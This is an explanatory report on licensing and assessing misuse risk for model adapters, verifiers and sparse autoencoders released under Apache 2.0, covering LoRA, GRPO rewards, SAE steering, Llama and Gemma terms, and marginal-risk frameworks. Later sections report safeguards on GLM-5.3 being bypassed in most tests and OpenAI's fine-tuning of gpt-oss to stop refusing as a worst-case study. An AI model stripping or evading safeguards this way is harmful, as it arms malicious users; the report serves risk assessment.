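# Releasing model adapters, verifiers and sparse autoencoders under Apache 2.0: misuse risk and what responsible-use terms can enforce

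## What the three kinds of file are, and what Apache 2.0 grants

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. A model is open-weight if anyone can download these numbers, even if its data and training code are not public. AI labs and academic groups also publish smaller files for use with open-weight models: adapters, which change how a model behaves; verifiers, which check its answers; and sparse autoencoders, which break its internal state into parts that a person may be able to read. Many of these files come with the Apache License 2.0, a permissive software licence from 2004, and a page of guidelines asking people to use the files responsibly.

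It is a little strange to pair a licence that allows any use with guidelines that discourage some uses. How much that matters depends on what harm someone could do with the files and on what the licence permits.

An invented release makes these questions concrete. A small lab starts from a base model, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. It has 36 layers, each of which passes on a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). The lab wants the model to do better at mathematics. It writes a verifier that marks answers, trains an adapter using those marks as the reward, and fits sparse autoencoders to the base model to see what happens inside it. It wants to publish all three under Apache 2.0, with a paragraph on responsible use. The model's dimensions are realistic. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen team describes its own sparse autoencoders, gives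 the same layer count and vector length for Qwen3-8B.

### The adapter

Ordinary fine-tuning updates every parameter and leaves the lab with a second model as large as the first. An adapter avoids this. It is a small file of extra trained parameters that changes the base model's behaviour when someone loads the two together. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed for models too large to copy for every task. They freeze each weight matrix $W$ and learn only a correction to it, stored as the product of two thin matrices:

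$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The adapter changes the output for an input $x$ from $Wx$ to $Wx + BAx$, with the second term scaled by a constant. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes $B$.

For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together. The full matrix holds 16,777,216, so the lab trains and ships about 0.8% as many numbers. If it adapts two such matrices in each of the 36 layers, the whole adapter has about 9.4 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 19 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the base model.

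The size of an adapter file is a poor guide to its effect on a model. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", and their results fit that hypothesis. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several standard models, and a rank of one or two was enough on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. At rank 4, they cut the file stored for each GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

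The adapter is useless on its own because $BA$ is a correction to particular matrices in a particular model. But anyone who has both the adapter and that model can compute $W + BA$ once and save the result. Hu and colleagues count this merging as an advantage because the merged model runs exactly as fast as the original. The merged model is also full-size and contains the base model's weights, so licensing it is different from licensing the 19-megabyte adapter.

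Many such files already exist. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing number of trained LoRA modules that are free to download from the model-sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face.

### The verifier

The verifier contains no trained parameters. It is ordinary code. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) defines a rule-based verifier as a large set of hand-written equivalence rules for deciding whether a model's answer matches the known one. The lab's version, much shortened, might run like this:

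```
function score(response, reference):
    answer = text after the last "Answer:" in response
    if there is no such text: return 0

    answer    = normalise(answer)      # trim spaces, drop a final full stop
    reference = normalise(reference)

    if answer and reference are the same text: return 1
    if both are numbers of equal value: return 1
    return 0
```

Suppose the reference is "1/2" and the model ends its working with "Answer: 0.5." The program extracts "0.5." and drops the full stop. The texts differ, but the numbers are equal, so the response scores 1.

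Programmers make different choices in each of those lines. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used verifiers on thousands of correct answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of them and the strictest 53.8%, and a trailing full stop or line break caused many of the rejections. One verifier also accepted 10,001 where the right answer was 10,000, because it tolerated a relative error of one part in ten thousand.

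These details matter because the score does more than grade a finished model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace to a training recipe called Tülu 3, the score is the reward that the model learns to raise. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to one problem, and the verifier gives each response a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, then compares each response with its group:

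$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

$\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the model writes eight responses and two are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the right ones and less likely to write responses like the wrong ones. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

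Gupta and Joshi observe that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. The formula doesn't refer to mathematics or truth, so someone who rewrites the comparison step to reward another property gets a training signal for that property instead.

Gupta and Joshi also describe verifiers that run a program against tests, check a formal proof, or use a second language model as a judge. The lab's verifier only compares answers. People might need it to train their own adapter, but not to use the finished one.

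### The sparse autoencoders

As the base model reads a sentence, each layer produces its 4,096 numbers per token. These are the model's activations, and a person looking at them sees very little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features from a large dictionary, then tries to rebuild the original vector from those features alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder and decoder are

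$$z = \text{ReLU}(E(x - c) + b)$$

$$\hat{x} = Dz + c$$

Here $E$ is the encoder matrix, $D$ is the decoder matrix, $z$ has one entry per feature, $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative entries into zeros. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$, while a penalty on the size of $z$ keeps most of its entries at zero. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule from earlier work by Makhzani and Frey that keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same rule, with $k$ at 50 or 100.

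Unlike the adapter, the full set of SAEs is larger than the model. Each SAE has 65,536 features and works on 4,096-dimensional activations, so its encoder and decoder matrices hold about 268 million numbers each, or roughly 537 million together. The lab has fitted one SAE to each of the model's 36 layers, for a total of about 19.3 billion parameters. That is more than twice the size of the model and about two thousand times the size of the adapter.

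Qwen's model card for the SAEs of a smaller model lists one file per layer, each containing the two matrices and the two offsets as arrays. The arrays are unlabelled, so a researcher who wants to know what a feature responds to can collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. The researcher can also start from a behaviour, run examples with and without it through the SAE, and pick the features whose average activation differs most.

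A feature that someone has identified is also a handle. Steering means changing a model's behaviour at run time by adding to or altering its activations, and with an SAE the usual form is

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In one case from *Qwen-Scope*, a model that had received an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its reply. The team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the mixing stopped. No weight in the model had changed. The same operation works on any feature that someone can find, which is why a toolkit for reading a model cannot be only that.

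SAE releases differ in their licences. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) lists the Llama Scope set under Apache 2.0 and Google's two Gemma Scope sets under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit.

### Apache 2.0, section by section

The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) has nine numbered sections, the first of which contains definitions. People can check most of their assumptions about the licence in a few minutes by reading it.

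Under Section 2, each contributor gives every recipient a copyright licence to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works from it, display and perform it publicly, sublicense it and distribute it. The licence is worldwide, free of charge, perpetual and irrevocable. Irrevocability matters most for the lab, because even if it takes its page down a week after publication, everyone who has downloaded the adapter can keep using it and passing on copies under the licence.

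Section 3 grants a similar but narrower licence to patents. A contributor licenses only those patent claims that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the work it went into. If the lab held a patent on the comparison method in its verifier, people who run the verifier would have a licence to that patent, but not to the lab's unrelated patents. A recipient who sues anyone, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses the patent licence for that work on the day of filing but keeps the copyright licence.

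Section 4 sets the conditions for passing the work on, changed or unchanged. The redistributor must

- include a copy of the licence;
- mark modified files prominently as modified;
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source form;
- reproduce the attribution notices from the NOTICE file, if the work has one.

Section 4 also lets people who modify the work put "additional or different license terms" on their modifications, or on a derivative work as a whole, so long as they still meet the conditions for the original. A company could extend the lab's verifier and sell the result under a contract that forbids military use. The lab's own version would still be available under Apache 2.0 to anyone who disliked the company's terms. A lab cannot turn its guidelines into licence conditions by putting them in a NOTICE file, because under Section 4 the file's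 contents are for information and "do not modify the License".

Sections 7 to 9 protect the people who give the work away. Under section 7 they provide it "as is", without warranties, and recipients alone are responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate to use. Section 8 excludes liability for damages, except where the law requires it, as with deliberate or grossly negligent acts, or where a contributor has agreed to it in writing. Section 9 lets a redistributor sell support or a warranty, but only on its own behalf, and it must shield the other contributors from any claims that follow. (Section 5 puts contributions from outsiders under the same licence unless they state otherwise, and section 6 withholds the licensor's names and trademarks.)

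Apache 2.0 does not restrict what the files are used for. Someone who loads the lab's adapter to write fraudulent letters may well be committing a crime, but is not breaching the licence. The conditions in section 4 apply only to redistribution, and concern notices and copies of the licence. Section 7 has the most relevant sentence, which makes users responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate but does not prohibit any use.

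### Licence, use policy and model card

If the licence does not limit purpose, a lab that wants limits has to write them in another document. Three documents are commonly used for this, and people often confuse them.

The licence is the legal permission. The Apache Software Foundation's web page *Apache License, Version 2.0* advises licensors to put a copy of the licence in a file called LICENSE and gives a short declaration to paste into individual files.

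A use policy sets out how the publisher wants people to use the release and what they should not do with it. A list of forbidden uses is usually called an acceptable use policy. A use policy is binding only if the licence or a contract makes it so.

The model card is the README file that describes a model in its repository on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. According to the site's documentation page *Model Cards*, it should cover the model's intended uses, limitations, training and evaluation results. Metadata at the top names the licence and, for an adapter, the base model. Visitors can use the licence entry to filter their searches, but the terms themselves are in the licence text.

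In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between cards, which provide information, use policies, which set norms, and licences, which have legal force. They argue that treating the three as interchangeable weakens control over what happens to a model after release. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, they found that 498 had a card and 106 had an acceptable use policy. They think Apache 2.0 leaves no room for limits on use, though courts may or may not agree about particular added terms. They propose a rewritten version of the licence for models, with a use policy attached as an exhibit.

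OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 had all three documents. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) offers the models under Apache 2.0 "and our gpt-oss usage policy". The policy is a separate file, and the smaller model's version, OpenAI's *Usage Policy*, is two sentences long. One sentence expresses a hope for safe, responsible and democratic use. In the other, the user agrees "to comply with all applicable law", which adds almost nothing to the user's existing legal obligations.

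Qwen put its restrictions on the SAEs in the model card, under the heading "Caution". It prohibits using them to interfere with model capabilities for non-scientific purposes or to generate several kinds of harmful content, and warns that violators automatically lose their authorisation. These restrictions are worded like licence terms but appear in the card's descriptive text, so a reader who checked only the licence field would miss them.

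### The rule against limiting fields of use

If the lab added a sentence to its licence forbidding, say, work on biological weapons, it would have to stop calling the release open source, at least as most programmers use the term. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten criteria that a software licence must meet. The sixth is that the licence must not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research.

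The Initiative says it wanted to stop licences that shut out commercial users, a reason that has little to do with dangerous uses. But the rule has no exception for harm, and genetic research is close to the kind of field that a cautious lab might now want to restrict. A responsible AI licence (RAIL) makes behavioural restrictions part of the permission itself, so it fails the definition however sensible those restrictions are.

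An open source licence also may not discriminate against persons or groups. Under the annotation to that criterion, a licence may remind people to obey export controls but may not incorporate the restrictions. The rights must apply to everyone who receives a copy, without a further agreement. The licence may not require a click to signal assent, because some copies are distributed in ways that do not allow one. A lab can still put guidelines next to an open source licence, but if it makes the permission depend on them, it can no longer call the licence open source.

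Apache 2.0 alone does not make everything in the release open source. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James reserves the term "Open Source AI" for systems whose developers release, alongside the weights, the training code and either the data or a detailed account of it, so that people can use, study, modify and share the systems without asking. The lab's verifier is source code, so it qualifies as open source software. If the lab posts only the weights of the adapter and the SAEs, they are open weights under a permissive licence and do not meet Steen-James's definition.

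### The decisions, in order

The grant in section 2 is irrevocable, so the lab has to do most of its thinking before it uploads anything. It has five decisions to make, and each limits the later ones.

1. Which licence each file may carry. The lab wrote the verifier and trained the adapter, but the base model came from someone else, with terms of its own, and so perhaps did some of the code and data.
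2. How much misuse risk each file adds beyond what people could already do without it. This is the marginal risk, and a 19-megabyte adapter, a page of code and 19 billion SAE parameters need different tests.
3. Whether to publish each file openly, to put it behind a gate where users identify themselves or accept terms, or to hold it back.
4. What the responsible-use terms should contain, and which document should hold them.
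5. Who would act if somebody ignored the terms: the lab in court, the site that hosts the files, or a regulator or prosecutor.

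## Checking which licence each file may carry

A lab can license only what it has the right to license. The suppliers of its base model, data and third-party code may have set conditions that also apply to anything made from that material.

Such conditions can bind the lab through copyright or contract. Under copyright, anyone who adapts a protected work needs the owner's permission, and the owner can attach conditions to it. A supplier can also require anyone who uses the model to accept a contract with its own definition of a derivative, which may be wider than the one in copyright law.

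It is uncertain how far copyright reaches for models, and courts have not settled whether it protects weights at all. Chae and colleagues observe that terms like modifying, merging and linking are fairly well defined for software. For a model, the possible derivatives include fine-tuned versions, its outputs, and other models trained to imitate those outputs (distillation). A small lab has little to gain by becoming the test case, so it should follow the terms as written and note where it is unclear whether they apply.

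### Listing the inputs

The check is mostly clerical. The lab lists everything that went into each file, finds the licence for each input, reads how that licence defines a derivative, and writes down the duties that carry over to the file. Then it picks a licence compatible with all those duties. If no licence is compatible, the lab has to replace an input.

In the invented release, the adapter came from the base model, a set of mathematics problems with reference answers, and the verifier's scores. The SAEs came from the base model and the text it processed while the lab recorded its activations. The verifier is the lab's code plus anything its programmers copied from other projects. Training libraries can usually be left off the list of sources, because their code runs during training but doesn't end up in the weights.

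Some inputs will have no licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 650,000 of 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face stated a licence. Of those, 61.5% used an open source licence and 12.1% used one that restricts behavioural use. If an input has no licence, its author keeps the rights by default, so the lab should ask for permission or use a different input.

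A training dataset's licence may forbid commercial use, or it may be share-alike, which means that adaptations must carry the same terms. It is unclear whether a model trained on the data counts as an adaptation. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the conditions carry over to the model, and argue that relicensing cannot make a model trained on non-commercial data compliant. But they also cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a US court found AI training to be an "exceedingly transformative" fair use. If training needs no permission from the copyright owner, the licence's conditions lose much of their force, at least in the United States and where the lab has not also accepted them by contract.

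The lab can't know which legal view will prevail. As Chae and colleagues note, a permissive licence on the weights does not stop a data owner from bringing a claim, and users of the weights take on that uncertainty. Mathematics problems are plentiful, so the lab has less to lose by choosing a dataset with permissive terms than by guessing how the law will be settled.

### What the base licences pass on

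If the base model is under Apache 2.0, the lab has little to worry about, because section 4 lets it put its own terms even on a derivative work. It therefore hardly matters whether an adapter counts as a derivative, which is arguable because the licence's definition excludes works that "remain separable from" the original.

Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, has a separate community licence for each version. The Llama 3.1 licence covers an 8-billion-parameter model, so it suits the example. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the company's own reading, in which the duties depend on how the new work relates to Llama:

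- Anyone who distributes a product or service built on Llama, including another AI model, must supply a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama".
- Anyone who uses Llama to train or improve another model, for example with text that Llama generated, must put "Llama" at the start of that model's name.
- Anyone who distributes copies of Llama itself must include a "Notice" text file with Meta's attribution.

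Meta reads "derivative" broadly. In the FAQ, for example, it treats a generative AI tool that a developer builds using Llama 3.1 as a derivative work of the model. On the model page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, Meta also incorporates its acceptable use policy into the licence by reference and requires users to follow it.

The terms also depend on the Llama version. According to Meta, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restrict the use of any part of the models to train another AI model, "LLM or otherwise", while Llama 3.1 and later allow it with attribution. The policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 withhold rights to the multimodal models from companies and individuals based in the European Union. A lab in Lyon that built on one of those multimodal models would have no right to do so, whatever licence it attached to the result.

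The *Gemma Terms of Use* cover Google's earlier Gemma models and are the strictest of the three. Google defines "Model Derivatives" as modifications to Gemma, works based on Gemma, and any other model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or outputs so that it performs similarly to Gemma. A model trained on Gemma's text to perform similarly is therefore a Model Derivative, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights.

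Anyone who distributes a Gemma derivative must provide a copy of the terms, mark modified files, include a Notice file, and write Google's use restrictions into their own licence "as an enforceable provision". The last requirement rules out plain Apache 2.0. Publishers may add their own terms only if these don't conflict with Google's, and a licence that allows use for any purpose does conflict. If a publisher breaches the agreement, Google can terminate it, and the publisher must then delete its copies of Gemma and the derivatives. A hosted demonstration also counts as distribution, although it doesn't need the Notice file.

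Both companies have since released models under different licences. Google released its Gemma 4 models under Apache 2.0 (*Gemma 4*, 2026), and the older Gemma terms now refer readers to a separate licence for them. Llama 4, the newest Llama generation on Meta's developer site, still has a community licence, but Meta has started another model family called Muse. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released under Apache 2.0 in August. Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presented a much larger model under a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms".

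A developer's name doesn't tell the lab which licence a model carries, and developers may change their licences from one year to the next. Licences can also become more open. In *Output derivatives clause*, posted to the Open Source Initiative's licence-review mailing list in December 2025, Moming noted that DeepSeek and Qwen had moved some models from custom licences to ones the Initiative approves. The lab should save the licence that came with the exact version it downloaded. If it trained its adapter on an older Gemma, it can't rely on Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence. To use those terms, it would have to train a new adapter on Gemma 4.

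### The adapter

Copyright law has not settled whether an adapter file is a separate work. The file contains $B$ and $A$ but none of the numbers in $W$, so one could call it separate, like a list of corrections sold without the book. But training shaped every number in $B$ and $A$ to fit $W$, and their only use is to alter $W$.

The contracts are easier to apply. An adapter very likely falls under Google's phrases "modifications to Gemma" and "works based on Gemma", so a lab using an older Gemma would need a licence that includes Google's restrictions. A Llama adapter is fairly clearly "built on" the model, so the lab would supply the Llama licence, display "Built with Llama" and choose a name such as Llama-Maths-8B-LoRA.

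The lab could still use Apache 2.0 for its own contribution to a Llama adapter, provided it makes clear that Meta's terms also apply. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did something similar with its distilled models, which it made by training other developers' smaller models on the outputs of its own large one. Chae and colleagues report that these models carry both the MIT licence and the terms of their original base models. DeepSeek releases its own contribution under MIT, while the base developer's terms continue to apply to the rest. Even careful publishers can miss details of those terms. DeepSeek named one of these models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, although Meta wants "Llama" at the start of the name.

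A wrong label does less damage on an adapter than on a merged model. Anyone who uses the adapter also has to obtain the base model and so comes under its terms. A user who saw only "Apache 2.0" on the adapter might be misled, but would still be bound by Meta's use policy. If the lab merges the adapter and uploads the full 16-gigabyte model, it is distributing Meta's weights itself, and by labelling them Apache 2.0 it would be offering rights it doesn't have. This is a good reason to publish the adapter unmerged.

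### The sparse autoencoders

The SAEs contain none of the base model's weights either. The lab trained them to reconstruct the model's activations, so they are more distantly related to the model than the adapter is. The people who drafted these licences probably weren't thinking about that kind of relationship.

The Llama 3.1 licence applies the naming rule to anyone who uses the Llama Materials "or any outputs or results" of them to create or train an AI model, and the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* has the same wording. The lab had to run Llama to collect the activations, so it used the Llama Materials themselves, whether or not an activation vector counts as an output or a result.

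It is still unclear whether an SAE is an "AI model". Goodfire, an interpretability company, calls its own SAEs "interpreter models", and a court might well agree. Starting the SAE's name with "Llama" takes no real effort. The need for a "Built with Llama" notice is less clear. Meta doesn't require it for a model that Llama merely helped to train, but an SAE is of no use without Llama's activations. The notice is also easy to add.

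The original Llama 3 is a worse starting point. If its licence does bar using any part of the model to train another AI model, "LLM or otherwise", the ban seems to cover an SAE. Meta invites researchers whose use is prohibited or unclear to write in, and considers requests case by case, so a lab that still wants to use the model should ask first.

The third part of Google's definition of derivatives in Gemma's older terms covers models made to perform similarly to Gemma, so it probably doesn't apply to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE reconstructs Gemma's activations at one layer, but it can't generate text, and nobody would use it in place of Gemma. However, the definition also includes "works based on Gemma", which could cover almost anything. A cautious lab would therefore treat its SAEs as derivatives and pass the terms on. A lab that used Apache 2.0 instead would have a reasonable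 argument but no ruling to support it.

Existing releases are weaker precedents than they look. Google released Gemma Scope 2, its SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, under CC BY 4.0, which has no list of forbidden uses, but Google owns Gemma and can exempt itself from Gemma's terms. Llama Scope is a better comparison because researchers outside Meta made it for Llama 3.1 8B. Its Apache licence is evidence that the team thought it could use that licence, not that Meta gave permission.

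Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* has "Open-Source" in its title but names no licence. The company released one SAE for layer 19 of the 8B model and one for layer 50 of the 70B model through its Hugging Face page. Anyone who wants to reuse them has to go by the licence in each repository. Goodfire trained the SAEs using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real conversations with language models, so a lab that copied the method would need to read that dataset's terms as well as Meta's.

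### The verifier

The verifier is a page of comparison rules that wasn't learned from any model, so a base model's licence usually doesn't apply to it. Little would change even if the lab included some of the base model's answers as test cases, because Google excludes outputs from its definition of derivatives and claims no rights in them, and Meta's naming rule covers only AI models.

Copied code can limit which licence a lab may use for its verifier. Programmers who need a function to normalise fractions, for example, are likely to take one from an existing verifier. If that project uses MIT or Apache 2.0, the lab can use the function as long as it keeps the notices. If the project uses a copyleft licence such as the GNU General Public License, derivatives must carry the same or compatible terms, so the lab can't release the combined program under Apache 2.0 alone. Writing a new function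 is usually the quickest solution.

Problems and reference answers that ship with the verifier keep their own licence, so they belong in a separate folder with a copy of that licence. If the lab replaces the verifier's rules with a small judge model fine-tuned from Llama, the new verifier is an AI model and needs the same licence check as the adapter.

The table below shows which licence each file in the invented release may carry, assuming that the data and borrowed code add no further conditions. The merged model has its own row because the lab might be tempted to upload it.

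| File | Base under Apache 2.0, such as Gemma 4 | Base under the Llama 3.1 licence | Base under the older Gemma terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 for the lab's contribution, together with the Llama licence; "Built with Llama"; name starts with "Llama" | Not Apache 2.0 alone; the licence must include Google's use restrictions, with a copy of the terms and a Notice file |
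| Merged model | Apache 2.0, with notices kept and changes marked | Llama licence for Meta's weights; the adapter's duties plus a Notice file | Same as the adapter, with modified files marked |
| SAEs | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 is probably available; name starts with "Llama"; supply the Llama licence as a precaution | Unsettled; pass the terms on to be safe |
| Verifier | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

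### Licence drift

Many publishers appear to skip this check. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compares the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the models derived from them. When a model derived from Gemma has a different licence from its parent, the new licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. The paper came out before Gemma 4, and Google's terms then required publishers to pass on restrictions that neither licence contains.

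Jewitt and colleagues followed licences further, from datasets to models and then into applications on GitHub. They call the loss of obligations along the way licence drift. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, up to April 2025, then searched GitHub for Python files containing the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They parsed the code to check that each program ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment, which left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They identified each repository's licences with a scanner and compared them with the models' licences, using a compatibility table they had extended to cover AI-specific terms.

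One study found licence conflicts in 17.5% of the links from dataset to model and 35.5% of those from model to application. Licences written for machine learning, which often restrict use, rarely carried over from model to application. Only 0.4% of the links from models with these licences led to an application with the same kind of licence, compared with 6.7% for non-commercial licences.

When Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links against the European Union's compatibility table, it flagged only 3.2%, so the 35.5% should not be read as the share of applications that a court would find in breach. Most of the gap arises because they read machine-learning licences as requiring an application to include the model's licence, even if its own code is under another one. But a repository that downloads Llama when somebody runs it contains no Llama weights, and an MIT label may describe its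 code accurately. Its author may still owe users a copy of Meta's licence, since Meta asks for one with any product built on Llama. Leaving out that copy is a smaller failing than giving away Meta's model on terms Meta never agreed to.

The 0.4% figure is more useful to the lab because it concerns what people further along the chain see. If the lab passes on Meta's or Google's restrictions with its adapter, most developers who build on it will probably leave them out. This could happen even if few of them act in bad faith. Jewitt and colleagues found that choosing a compatible licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

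## Estimating the misuse risk a release adds

A lab that has sorted out its licences still has to consider misuse. Estimating the marginal risk, the harm that the release itself adds, is more useful than asking whether the files could help someone do harm, because that was already true of the base model and is true of almost any file.

Researchers worked out the method around 2024, when the US government was considering whether to restrict open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk and applied it to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They concluded that existing research wasn't good enough to estimate how much risk open models added. The framework also helped explain why people disagreed, because earlier studies had covered different parts of it and made different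 assumptions.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) weighed the marginal risks of open models against their benefits in its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them for now.

### The steps

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues proposed. An assessor specifies the threat, analyses the existing risk and the existing defences, gives evidence of the marginal risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainty. The lab can combine the two steps about defences and add the benefits, as NTIA did. For the mathematics adapter, the work might go like this:

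1. Name the actor and the harm. "Criminals might misuse the adapter" is too vague to check. A student who runs the adapted model on a laptop to cheat in a maths exam, with the internet switched off, is specific enough. The lab repeats the exercise for each harm it takes seriously.
2. Establish what that person can do now. The student can't reach an online chatbot during the exam, so the lab should compare the adapted model with others that run on a laptop, including its own base model without the adapter.
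3. Estimate what the file adds. The lab could give all these models the same past papers. If the adapter raises the mark from 61% to 64%, hardly anyone will cheat because of it. A rise from 40% to 80% would be another matter.
4. Account for defences. Some exam software stops other programs from running, and it would stop the adapted model too. A way of cheating that nobody can yet detect would count for more.
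5. Set the benefits against the harm. Many more students might use the adapter to practise, and other researchers could check the lab's results. The lab should count only the benefits that the release adds, since those students have other models too.
6. State the uncertainty. The lab writes down which figures it measured, which it guessed, and which guess would change the decision if it were wrong.

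It is easy to pick the wrong actor in the first step. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe four kinds: ordinary users who rely on tools made by others, skilled developers who can train a LoRA on a single machine, professional teams who can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. They argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any single group. A professional team can modify and publish a model, which ordinary users can then run without any of the team's skills. Similarly, one skilled developer can make an adapter that anyone who can follow instructions can load.

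### What has changed since 2024

NTIA recommended that the government track how long capabilities take to spread from closed models to open ones, according to a summary by the Benton Institute. That lag has since shrunk, at least for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Similarly, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

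Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They judged that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do but could also help defenders. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

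It is harder to show that the release has led to harm. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) relays an observation by Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is weak evidence of safety, because attacks can go unnoticed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can centrally monitor an open-weight model, and that researchers struggle to follow where such models spread and what people do with them. Testers measure the capabilities of open models far better than they did in 2024, but they still know little about the resulting harm.

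### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Publishers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently their models refuse dangerous requests. Refusal rates describe a model as released, but an attacker can retrain it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

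OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They then did what this attacker might do, using OpenAI's training methods on the larger gpt-oss model. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biology tasks, with access to a web browser. They trained another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find. They did not release either version.

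The comparison models were three open-weight models that people could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

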